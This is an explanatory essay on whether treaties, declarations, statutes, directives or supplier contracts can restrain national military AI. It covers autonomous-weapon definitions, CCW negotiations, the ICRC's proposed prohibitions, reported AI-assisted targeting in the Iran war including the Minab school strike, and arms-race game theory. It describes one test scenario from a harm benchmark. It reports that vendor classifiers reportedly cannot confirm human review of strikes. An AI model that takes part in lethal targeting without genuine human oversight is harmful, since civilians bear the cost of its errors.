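# Whether treaties or policy can restrain national military AI programmes

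## Military AI and the ways of restraining it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from ordering spare parts and sifting intelligence to picking targets and guiding weapons. In the recent wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran, its use has moved close to the moment of the strike. Since 2014 states have met at the United Nations to discuss limits on one kind of military AI, weapons that choose their own targets. As of early December 2026, no treaty deals specifically with such weapons. The latest conference on them ended in November with two more years of expert talks planned and no decision on whether the result will be binding, the Turkish outlet Anews reported.

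The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, already covers AI weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians (distinction), to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military gain (proportionality), and to take feasible steps to spare civilians (precaution). Governments disagree about whether AI needs further rules. Whether competing armies would obey such rules is a separate and probably harder question.

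### Three different things to restrain

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One fielded example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for enemy radars. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, analyses it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch the Harpy without knowing where any radar is. It compares the emissions it detects with a stored library of air-defence signatures and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar goes quiet. People decided beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, filled the library and set how close a match must be, but nobody picked the particular radar that the weapon hits. Sari sees this as the legal difficulty, because the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under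 attack. Rocket launchers may be lawful targets in general, but that does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher rather than, in his example, an ice-cream van.

Autonomy and AI are different properties, though people often confuse them. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a person flies them and decides when to fire.

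A decision-support system recommends targets or actions to a person, who then decides. One such system, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours in the war with Iran, according to an account by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, that came out in court filings in June 2026. That is about one target every three minutes. Many people presumably worked in parallel, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on each target. The worry is that people may exercise little judgment when they approve targets at this pace. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not address that problem, because a person still formally makes every decision.

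Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Companies mostly build these for civilian customers, and armed forces then adopt them, though a government could also commission its own for national security. US forces reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the Iran war to analyse intelligence and help prioritise targets. Civilians use the same model to write software. Since there is no weapon to count or inspect, any restraint has to apply to the model's training, the processing power behind it (known as compute), or the terms on which the company sells access. The categories overlap in practice. The filings about Maven also disclosed that a government version of Grok, another frontier model, ran inside it.

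### One drone attack, three arrangements

Suppose a brigade sends an armed drone to hunt air-defence vehicles along ten kilometres of road.

With a human *in the loop*, a drone's camera picks up a vehicle, the software labels it a launcher, and the image goes to an operator. She checks the vehicle and its surroundings, and the drone attacks only if she presses a key.

With a human *on the loop*, the operator sees the same image with a ten-second countdown. If she does not cancel, the drone attacks when the countdown ends. How well she can supervise it depends on whether ten seconds is enough time to judge the image and on how many other drones she is watching.

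With the human *out of the loop*, the operator enters the stretch of road, the class of vehicle and a two-hour limit before launch, and the drone then flies with its radio silent. It finds a vehicle, matches it to the class and attacks, and the operator may learn of the attack later or not at all.

A drone can have the same airframe, camera and recognition software whether a person must approve each attack (in-the-loop), supervises and can intervene (on-the-loop), or has no role (out-of-the-loop). The difference is then a software setting, and the enemy's actions affect which setting commanders prefer. Jamming cuts the link between drone and operator, which makes an in-the-loop drone useless. Ukraine's army developed autonomous attack drones in 2024 for this reason. Fast attacks are another reason to reduce human control. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with on-the-loop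 modes, to protect bases and vehicles from attacks that arrive too fast for a person to answer each one.

The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* equates full autonomy with "out of the loop" and human supervision with "on the loop". The Pentagon's formal definition of an autonomous weapon covers both, because it includes weapons whose operators can override them but do not have to act.

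Many states and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over every weapon. The phrase has no agreed definition, and an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) argues that much of the trouble comes from the word "meaningful", which it considers too vague and contentious. It proposes "mindful" instead. American policy uses a looser standard, under which designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*). That wording doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, so an operator who specifies a road, a vehicle class and a time limit might well satisfy it.

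### Why states cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is

How a treaty defines autonomous weapons determines which states' arsenals it restricts. In 2011 the British defence ministry limited the term to systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, published by Air University, the US Air Force's academic arm, objects that this seems to require something close to a self-aware machine, which hardly any state would want to build. A government could therefore sign a total ban on weapons defined this way without giving anything up.

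The more common approach defines an autonomous weapon only by whether it selects and engages targets by itself once someone has switched it on. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that this definition covers ordinary equipment that is decades old. Ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles, in service since the 1970s, meet it. States that rely on such defences will not join a ban that covers them, so they ask for exceptions or a narrower definition, and other states suspect that the exceptions will make the ban ineffective.

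The same weapon can be either semi-autonomous or autonomous. The United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. Under American definitions, the missile is semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank for itself. Because the classification depends on how the missile is used, someone inspecting it in a depot could not tell which it was.

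Most of the drafting has taken place in the Group of Governmental Experts of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Much of the argument there has been over which verbs to use. In May 2025 the group dropped "identify" from its draft, leaving "select and engage". The word was one of the most debated issues of the week at the September session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will. The group restored it that December.

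The scope of a definition of autonomous weapons depends partly on whether its verbs are joined by "and" or "or". A missile that homes in unaided on a tank chosen by its crew engages a target by itself but does not identify or select one. A definition that requires all three functions excludes this missile, while one that requires any of them, as in a Senate bill before the U.S. Congress ("identify, select, or engage"), appears to include it, at least on that clause alone. Requiring all three risks making the definition too narrow, because a state could give a person a token part in identification and claim that the weapon is not autonomous. Sari would go back to "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification, because people and machines share both tasks in practice.

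In September 2026 the experts agreed on wording that covers weapons and components that together can identify, select and engage a target with force, without intervention by the operator. The chair called it a working characterisation. In an unofficial United Nations transcript, he says that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group considered but did not adopt proposals based on a system's purpose. He also made a distinction that applies to the drone on the road. If the people planning the attack have settled on a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the targets, but if they have named only a class of target and the system finds the members, it counts as autonomous.

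This definition is clearer than any before it. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2026), which promotes the law of armed conflict, called the definition in the July draft of the experts' report workable and urged states not to narrow it. The problem of the American missile remains, however, because the test rests on capability while the exclusion depends on use, specifically on what the planners did before a given launch. Türkiye also stated for the record that it regards the wording as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings, so states have a shared description but no legal definition.

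The United States once thought it unnecessary to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, arguing that humanitarian law applies to every weapon whatever its name. It conceded in a later submission that disagreement over the characteristics of these weapons had led states to expect different outcomes from the talks. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole software-run kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would blur the line between autonomous weapons and decision support. Company statements have not clarified the terms either. On ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, found Anthropic's position reasonable but complained that nobody knows what the company means by "fully autonomous weapons".

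### The instruments

Governments, legislatures and companies have six main instruments for restraining any of this.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or protocol | States that join | Any party, for itself, usually after notice | Protest or countermeasures by other states; prosecution of individuals if the act is a war crime |
| Political declaration | Nobody in law | Any government that endorsed it, at any time | Embarrassment, diplomatic pressure |
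| Confidence-building measure | Usually nobody in law | Either side, by ceasing to take part | Lost trust; the other side stops too |
| Statute | The state's own government and forces | The legislature | Court orders, loss of funds, inquiries, penalties if the statute provides them |
| Executive directive | Officials and officers under the issuing authority | That authority, its superiors or its successors | Internal discipline |
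| Supplier's contract terms | The company and the agency that signed | The two together; either may decline to renew | Lawsuit, termination, cut-off of service |

A treaty takes longer to make than other restraints on military AI and is harder to leave. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a party must give a year's notice before leaving. But the CCW has no inspectors, and a new protocol would not bind states that chose not to join it.

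States can agree on political declarations faster than on treaties because declarations commit them to less. In November 2023 the United States announced a declaration on legal reviews and caution in military AI, backed by 31 states. Confidence-building measures require even less. A hotline or advance notice of a test lowers the chance that one side misreads the other, but doesn't limit what either side can build.

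National laws and policies apply to the people who would use the weapons and don't require a rival's consent, but a directive is much easier to change than a statute. To change a US statute, a majority in each house of Congress must normally agree and the president must sign, or Congress must override a veto. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, bans no type of weapon and only sets which ones need extra review, as Lawfare explains. The executive branch can change it without Congress, and on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

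Contract terms are the newest of these restraints and the least tested. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has an agreement with the Pentagon that it meant to back with classifiers, filters that screen what a model takes in and produces. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* cites a source who told The Verge that the classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a targeting decision before the strike, and that OpenAI could not use them to block an action the government had determined to be legal. This account rests on one unnamed source, and outsiders have not seen the full contract. If the source is right, OpenAI has little means of checking whether the Pentagon keeps its promise.

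### Development, possession and use

A limit can apply to a weapon's use, possession or development. A rule on use might let a brigade own a drone that can attack without human input, but forbid the brigade to use that mode over a town. A rule on possession would forbid the army to keep drones with that mode, and a rule on development would bar engineers from writing or testing the software for it.

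The CCW tends to focus on the use of weapons, and its full title refers to restrictions "on the use of" certain weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts' final text lost its references to design and development after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. However, the chair told a later meeting that the text still has measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye nonetheless stated for the record that nothing in the text should affect research and development or require anyone to share source code.

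Rules on use are the easiest for states to accept and perhaps the hardest for outsiders to check, because the wreckage from a strike doesn't show whether an operator approved it, let it proceed or had no involvement. Rules on possession are also hard to check when the banned feature is a software mode. Limits on development would apply earlier, but checking them would require access to laboratories. Frontier AI may be an exception because training it takes so much compute that outsiders might notice, and proposals to limit it tend to start with compute.

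### Where the views part

Some people think only a binding treaty will restrain military AI, while others think states will build it whatever they sign. Others take a middle position and would settle for narrow agreements among rival states. A separate group would limit the most advanced AI itself, regardless of who uses it.

Much of the disagreement over restraining military AI is factual. People disagree about whether rivals will accept limits when each sees the other's precautions as a threat and arms in response, which scholars call the security dilemma. They also disagree about whether past limits on weapons held once they became a disadvantage in war, and about verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, in this case with software as the evidence. It is unclear how far national rules bind a government's own forces, since the government that writes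 the rules can often waive them. It is also unclear whether warnings from the officers and engineers who know the systems' faults reach the people who make the decisions.

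## The case for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons

Most of the world's governments say they want a treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), counts 130 of them. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to conclude one by 2026, a deadline states have now missed. Despite the coalition's name, the proposed treaty would outlaw only some autonomous weapons and let armies keep the rest under conditions.

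### What the treaty would prohibit and regulate

The ICRC has recommended much the same rules since 2021, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the legal reasoning behind them. The two-tier treaty the ICRC recommends would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate all the others.

The treaty would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander would need to know what the sensors measure, what pattern triggers a strike, and how bad weather or enemy deception might mislead the weapon. The ICRC compares using a weapon without this knowledge to firing blind, which the law already forbids. It worries most about software that keeps learning after launch and swarms whose members interact in ways nobody programmed. But its closing list of weapons likely to be prohibited includes those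 "which incorporate machine learning", without specifying that the learning must continue after launch. Engineers can train a drone's recognition software and then freeze it before the drone flies. Such a drone could be legal if the prohibition covers only software that keeps learning, but suspect if it covers all machine learning.

The treaty would also prohibit weapons designed or used to attack people directly, such as a drone that searches for soldiers on foot. A drone that destroys a tank and kills its crew would presumably stay legal, because its target is the tank.

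Every other autonomous weapon would have to stay within limits. For the air-defence-hunting drone described earlier, sent out of the loop along ten kilometres of road for two hours, they would work roughly like this:

| Limit | Effect on the drone |
|---|---|
| Targets: only objects that are military by nature | Air-defence vehicles qualify |
| Duration and area | Two hours and ten kilometres might pass, since the ICRC names no maximum |
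| Scale, including the number of engagements | Planners must cap how many vehicles it may attack |
| Situation: no civilians or civilian objects present | The army cannot use it if civilians are on the road |
| Supervision: a person can monitor it, step in and switch it off, as far as feasible | With no radio link, it needs a reliable way to destroy or disable itself |

Tanks, radars and warships are "military by nature", whereas other objects become lawful targets only through how people use them. A hotel is a lawful target while it houses troops, and so is a civilian truck while it carries soldiers to the front. The truck's status changes when the soldiers climb out, and an identical truck behind it may be full of fleeing families. A sensor that matches shapes can't tell these cases apart, so the ICRC would bar autonomous weapons from attacking such targets.

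The limit on situations would probably restrict armies most, because it rules out most fighting in towns. The ICRC argues that its limits mostly match existing practice. Armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, usually where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a person supervising. But the ICRC also sees armies moving away from this practice, towards swarms and loitering munitions with a wider range of targets.

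### Why supporters want more specific law

The legal argument for a treaty is that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must judge whether the attack is lawful without knowing what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. According to the ICRC, she must therefore assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. She can do this only if the possible strikes are few, so the proposed limits focus on area, time and targets.

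Existing law doesn't specify how few is few enough, and lawyers disagree about more basic matters. Some hold that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, others that it begins when a target triggers it. They also disagree about whether a weapon that strikes ten times has carried out one attack or ten. The answer affects proportionality, because a commander who may treat ten strikes as one attack can weigh a large military gain from one strike against civilian deaths in another. The ICRC holds that each engagement is a separate attack that begins at activation, but it allows commanders to consider linked strikes together, for example when several help break a single air-defence system.

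Attacks on people raise the hardest problems. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is immediately protected from attack, but countries have not agreed on a gesture for surrender. Canada and the United States read a white flag as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium read it as surrender. To a sensor, a man laying down his rifle may look much like a man about to raise it. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that large numbers of these weapons, unable to recognise surrender, might leave no survivors, and the law has long forbidden fighting on that basis.

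### Accountability, dignity and armed groups

Advocates also fear that nobody will answer for unlawful deaths. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, lists the erosion of accountability among the dangers of these weapons. The ICRC leaves the subject out of its legal paper, though it insists that a person always decides to launch the weapon and remains answerable for the attack. On that view someone is always legally responsible, and the difficulty lies in proving a crime.

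The American strike on a school at Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how difficult prosecution is even when people approve the target. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that if nobody involved knew the building was a school, prosecutors could not show an intentional attack on civilians. It describes dereliction of duty under US military law as a more realistic charge because it does not require such intent. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* treats a gross failure to verify a target as possible evidence of intent or recklessness. With an autonomous weapon, prosecutors would also have to establish what the commander expected the software to hit. A treaty could make prosecution easier by making the deployment itself the breach. A commander who sent such a weapon into a crowded town would then have broken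 the rule whatever she knew about the victims, although states would still need to write that rule into their criminal law.

The moral objection applies even to autonomous weapons that make no mistakes. In its 2021 position, the ICRC objected to replacing human decisions about life and death with "sensor, software and machine processes". L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* summarises the concern as a loss of human agency and dignity and an erosion of moral responsibility. On this view, only a person should decide to kill, and that person should recognise the victim as human and live with the decision afterwards. A sceptic can reply that an artilleryman who shells a grid square doesn't consider his victims individually either. Supporters would say that he at least chose that place and moment. The argument probably won't persuade anyone who doesn't already find this distinction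 important.

The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, Anews reported. This is perhaps the weakest argument for a treaty, because although a treaty could reduce the number of factories that make such weapons and the stocks from which they leak, it would do less to stop someone from loading recognition software onto a commercial drone.

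### States that refuse to join

The major military powers may well stay out of a treaty, but Stop Killer Robots argues that willing states should go ahead anyway, to protect the norms that the others are eroding. Earlier treaties lend this argument some support. The United States never joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the modern rules on targets and precautions. Just Security still applies those rules to the Minab strike, because lawyers widely regard them as customary law that binds every state. It adds that the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, shapes how most American partners and allies view armed conflict, although the United States is not a party to it either.

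A treaty on autonomous weapons could influence states that don't join it in the same two ways, through custom and through allies. But custom takes time to form, and it forms even more slowly or not at all when the states with the largest arsenals object from the start. The ICRC concedes that anti-personnel mines have not been completely eliminated because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their adversaries do.

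### Evidence from Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Stop Killer Robots says armies are deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a given attack, so outsiders can't easily tell how common autonomous attacks are. Some Ukrainian drone makers told Air Force Times that they keep a person in charge of the final strike because of the risk to civilians. One developer said automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. But these companies were describing their own products, and their customers have a strong reason to want drones that can strike without an operator, since jamming can cut the operator's link.

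On Gaza, Stop Killer Robots cites +972 Magazine's reporting on Lavender, an Israeli army system. The magazine alleged that Lavender marked people as suspected militants for officers to approve, but the army denied using AI this way. Even if the allegation is true, Lavender recommended targets and people ordered the strikes.

The gravest case is Minab, where missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and the pharmacy beside it on the first morning of the war with Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Weapons experts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. By about 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and commercial satellite images from the following year showed a football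 field and bright paint, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. American targeting data still listed it as a military site. Officials told Bloomberg that an analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database.

The Pentagon has investigated the Iran school strike, but in October it planned to withhold its report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report doesn't appear to have been released since. Outsiders know about AI's role only from officials' public remarks and leaks.

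The public remarks establish that AI helped select targets in the campaign as a whole, but not that it put the school on the list. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that people made the final decision on what to strike.

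The leaks contain more serious allegations. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds, from the same Bloomberg investigation, that Maven had compressed hours of work on target lists into minutes and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

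Sources who spoke to CNN describe almost the opposite failure. They say the Pentagon's target-development software carried warnings to re-check old intelligence and staff ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Both accounts could be true of different people or different software, but staff would need to trust the software less to fix the first failure and heed it more to fix the second. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who put the blame on people.

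Reports also differ about the role of Claude, which ran inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says Claude doesn't directly create targets, but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Neither account ties Claude to the decision to strike the school.

The Minab strike is strong evidence that hurried targeting can go terribly wrong in a process built around AI, but it is weak evidence for this treaty, because people approved the Tomahawk's coordinates and the ICRC's paper excludes decision-support software such as Maven and Lavender. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that even asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because such software is part of the whole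 system through which an army targets. If that is right, campaigners who cite Minab need rules for that system, and the two-tier proposal has none. The case does support one of the ICRC's premises, that an object's status can change long after someone has classified it.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States has argued in Geneva that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon, so special rules are unnecessary. This argument has considerable merit. The law already prohibits weapons that armies cannot aim at a specific military target, and states that joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons for legality. The ICRC itself says that a rigorous review should already produce many of the limits it proposes. Opponents of a treaty can fairly ask what it would add. The Minab strike also supports their case, since nobody doubts that the law protects a school full of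 children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) traces the strike to a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a breach of existing law.

The ICRC replies that states read the existing rules differently and that a treaty would settle what they mean. This is convincing where states do disagree, as they do about when an attack begins. It is less convincing for the proposed ban on weapons that target people, because the ICRC bases that ban on ethics and a significant risk of violations, which does not show that every such weapon must break the law. Supporters would make a clearer case if they said that this ban would be new law.

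A better reply from the treaty's supporters is that the law requires only "feasible" precautions, and what is feasible depends on the time and staff available. Both ran short when the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in a day. A rule that keeps autonomous weapons away from civilians would not loosen as the pace increased. The supporters have the stronger argument that specific rules would add something, but this does not settle whether armies would obey them in a war like that one.

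### Whether autonomy could spare civilians

Defenders of autonomous weapons say these weapons may kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Software doesn't panic or take revenge, and a drone can wait for a clearer image because it has no crew at risk. If autonomous weapons become more accurate than people, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

The public evidence doesn't yet show such an advantage. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with roughly 60% accuracy, against 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old and may well understate what the software can do now. They also measure only recognition, while a lawful decision to fire also requires other judgments, such as whether a man holding a rifle is surrendering it.

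Semafor raises a different problem, which is that automation allows more strikes. Suppose that soldiers hit the wrong target in 5 of every 100 strikes and a machine in only 2. If the machine lets the army carry out 1,000 strikes instead of 100, the number of wrong strikes rises from 5 to 20. A lower error rate therefore need not mean fewer civilian deaths, though the extra strikes might also shorten the war, so this example doesn't settle whether automation would kill more civilians overall.

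Much of the two-tier proposal survives this objection, because it would let armies use precise autonomous weapons against military objects. The ICRC also argues that the duty of precaution may oblige a commander to pick a weapon that lets a person step in, if that would reduce civilian harm. By the same logic, the duty might one day oblige her to pick the autonomous weapon. The ban on targeting people is more vulnerable, because it would still apply if machines became demonstrably better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Only the moral objection would then support the ban.

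Some officers doubt that people can supervise these weapons. In January 2021 General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, said he was not sure any human could keep up with a drone swarm (Defense One, 2021). He was talking about defence against a swarm. The ICRC's rules seem to allow this, because the targets would be enemy drones, which are military by nature, and the rules require supervision only as far as it is feasible. The rules would still bar an attacking swarm over a city, for reasons other than supervision.

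### Whether the definitions would last

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by what they do, which is a good answer to critics who expect new technology to make any agreed definition obsolete. Its definition applies whatever the hardware, so it covers old-fashioned mines as well as drones. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them, and a lawyer can still apply that idea to a drone.

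The ban on unpredictable weapons will become outdated sooner, because what engineers can explain and predict changes from year to year. Governments would have to keep revisiting which systems it covers. The ICRC's argument from current practice may become outdated soonest. The ICRC defends the ban on targeting people partly by arguing that armies now use autonomous weapons against objects, and it says the ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone develops anti-personnel versions. If armies field such weapons while the talks continue, negotiators will have to ask governments to give up weapons they already own.

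## The case that states will build military AI regardless

Many officials and scholars of international relations, whether or not they like autonomous weapons, expect governments to refuse to limit their military AI programmes. They think a government that expects its rivals to build military AI will build it too, whatever treaties it has signed and however well safety advocates argue, because being the only one to hold back is too dangerous.

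Leaders have linked AI to national power for years. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will become "ruler of the world". In 2019 Gregory Allen, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders see AI as critical to future military and economic power. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) quotes that line and disputes it.

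The prediction rests on the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. Suppose a country buys AI-guided interceptors to defend its airfields against drones. Its neighbour knows that the software could be retrained on different images to chase trucks. The neighbour buys similar software to be safe, and the first country takes the purchase as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis thought the dilemma was milder when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, which they often can't do with software. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) argues that competition in AI fits this pattern even if it isn't an arms race, because it is hard to predict how a rival will use a new technology.

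### The pressures to build

The clearest reason for states to build military AI is military advantage. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). In Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*, Benjamin Jensen of CSIS points to $100,000 drones that destroy radars worth millions and says a drone can hold a frontline position in place of a soldier. People pilot many of these drones, so the figures are better evidence for the value of cheap drones than for the value of AI. But a force with far more drones than pilots has an obvious use for software that flies them.

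Governments also fear what rivals may be building in secret. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI, unlike planes and missiles, is hard to count, and that its capabilities are hard to measure. Two governments can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Inspections might settle the matter, but they carry risks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose a state's other secrets. An inspector who reads a drone's code to confirm that it has no autonomous mode may also learn how to jam the drone.

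Arms control is also difficult because military AI grows out of civilian technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, assess dual-use technologies by how easily outsiders can tell the military version from the civilian one and how far the technology has spread through the economy and the armed forces. Arms control works best when the two versions look different and the technology has not spread far. General-purpose AI meets neither condition. Even Katzke and Futerman, who want states to cooperate on the most advanced AI, accept that arms control "for AI in general is therefore unlikely to succeed".

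The supply chain for military AI supports this case. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found in 2021 that most of the Chinese military's suppliers of AI equipment were private technology companies founded after 2010, rather than state arms makers. Defense One reported in September 2026 that Russia was using American-built AI for attack drones and cyberattacks. A treaty that stopped every arms factory from working on AI would not affect most of this supply.

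Speed is another reason to automate weapons. If a person needs ten seconds to approve each defensive shot and the attacker's drones arrive one per second, most of the drones get through. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* describes swarms meant to force an enemy to track dozens or even hundreds of targets at once. The need for speed is a strong argument for automatic defences, which the ICRC's proposed rules would largely allow anyway, but a weaker one for letting software choose targets in a slow campaign against buildings, where the attacker decides when to strike.

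War makes governments more willing to use unreliable weapons. One Ukrainian developer described automatic targeting that misses more than half of its targets, but even that is better than a jammed drone that hits nothing. A government that is losing ground every week probably won't wait for better software, as it could in peacetime.

Another problem with safety advocacy is that campaigners can lobby Congress, sue the Pentagon and embarrass American companies, but have far less influence in Moscow or Beijing. If they succeeded only in the countries where they can operate, those countries would be restraining themselves while others did not.

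### The choice in numbers

Game theory shows why that outcome frightens governments so much. Suppose two rival states must each decide whether to build a new class of AI weapon or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented, and only their ranking matters for most of what follows. Each pair lists state A's payoff first, then state B's.

| Choices | Payoffs if building alone brings a clear advantage | Payoffs if accidents spoil the advantage |
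|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only A builds | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only B builds | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both build | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If state B restrains, state A gets 4 by building military AI and 3 by restraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by restraining. A should therefore build in either case, and B reasons in the same way. Both build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to restrain doesn't change it, because each state does better by breaking the promise whether or not the other keeps it.

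*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which a defence minister is negotiating with a rival over strike drones that can kill without human confirmation. A verified limit would keep the two sides roughly equal, but the best outcome for the minister is to speed up development while the rival actually holds back.

The payoffs change if the weapons are unreliable. If they hit the wrong targets or start a clash that nobody ordered, the lone builder's payoff might fall from 4 to 2. When B restrains, A then gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by building. Mutual restraint is now stable, since neither state gains by leaving it. But if A expects B to build, A still gets 1 by building and 0 by restraining, so mutual building is also stable. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. Both states prefer mutual restraint, but each will restrain only if it is confident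 enough that the other will.

The payoffs also determine how confident A must be that B will restrain. If A puts that probability at *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so restraint is better when *p* is above 50%. If mutual restraint were worth 6 instead of 3, restraint would be better when *p* is above 20%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that imperfect checks could support a deal when a race would be disastrous. How often inspectors would have to catch cheating is a separate calculation.

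In practice, the game changes only if both governments believe that the lone builder's payoff is below 3. If A thinks building alone is worth 2 but B thinks it is worth 4, B will build whatever A does, and A, expecting this, will build too. A may also build because it wrongly thinks that B sees an advantage in building alone. Safety advocates therefore need to convince both governments that these weapons are dangerous, and each government needs to know that the other is convinced.

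Accidents make restraint stable in this example, but engineers are working to reduce them, which is awkward for advocates of restraint. An army that hears its drones misidentify trucks may well improve the drones, which would push the lone builder's payoff back towards 4.

The example also leaves the payoff at 1 when both states build, although accidents would presumably hurt them then too. This assumes that an unreliable weapon is still better than none against an armed enemy, which is roughly Ukraine's position. If accidents were so bad that building was worth less than 0 even against an armed rival, a state should hold back no matter what its rival did. Some people believe this about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, but few governments seem to believe it about drones.

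*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a number for the intensity of the rivalry. If that number is 1 and both states have a capability of 10, each has a security of 0. If one pauses for safety while the other grows to 12, the security of the state that paused drops to −2. The paper concludes that competitors will cut safety to the lowest level they can tolerate. However, its security formula has no term for accidents. It describes how governments behave if they care only about relative strength, and whether they do is the point in dispute.

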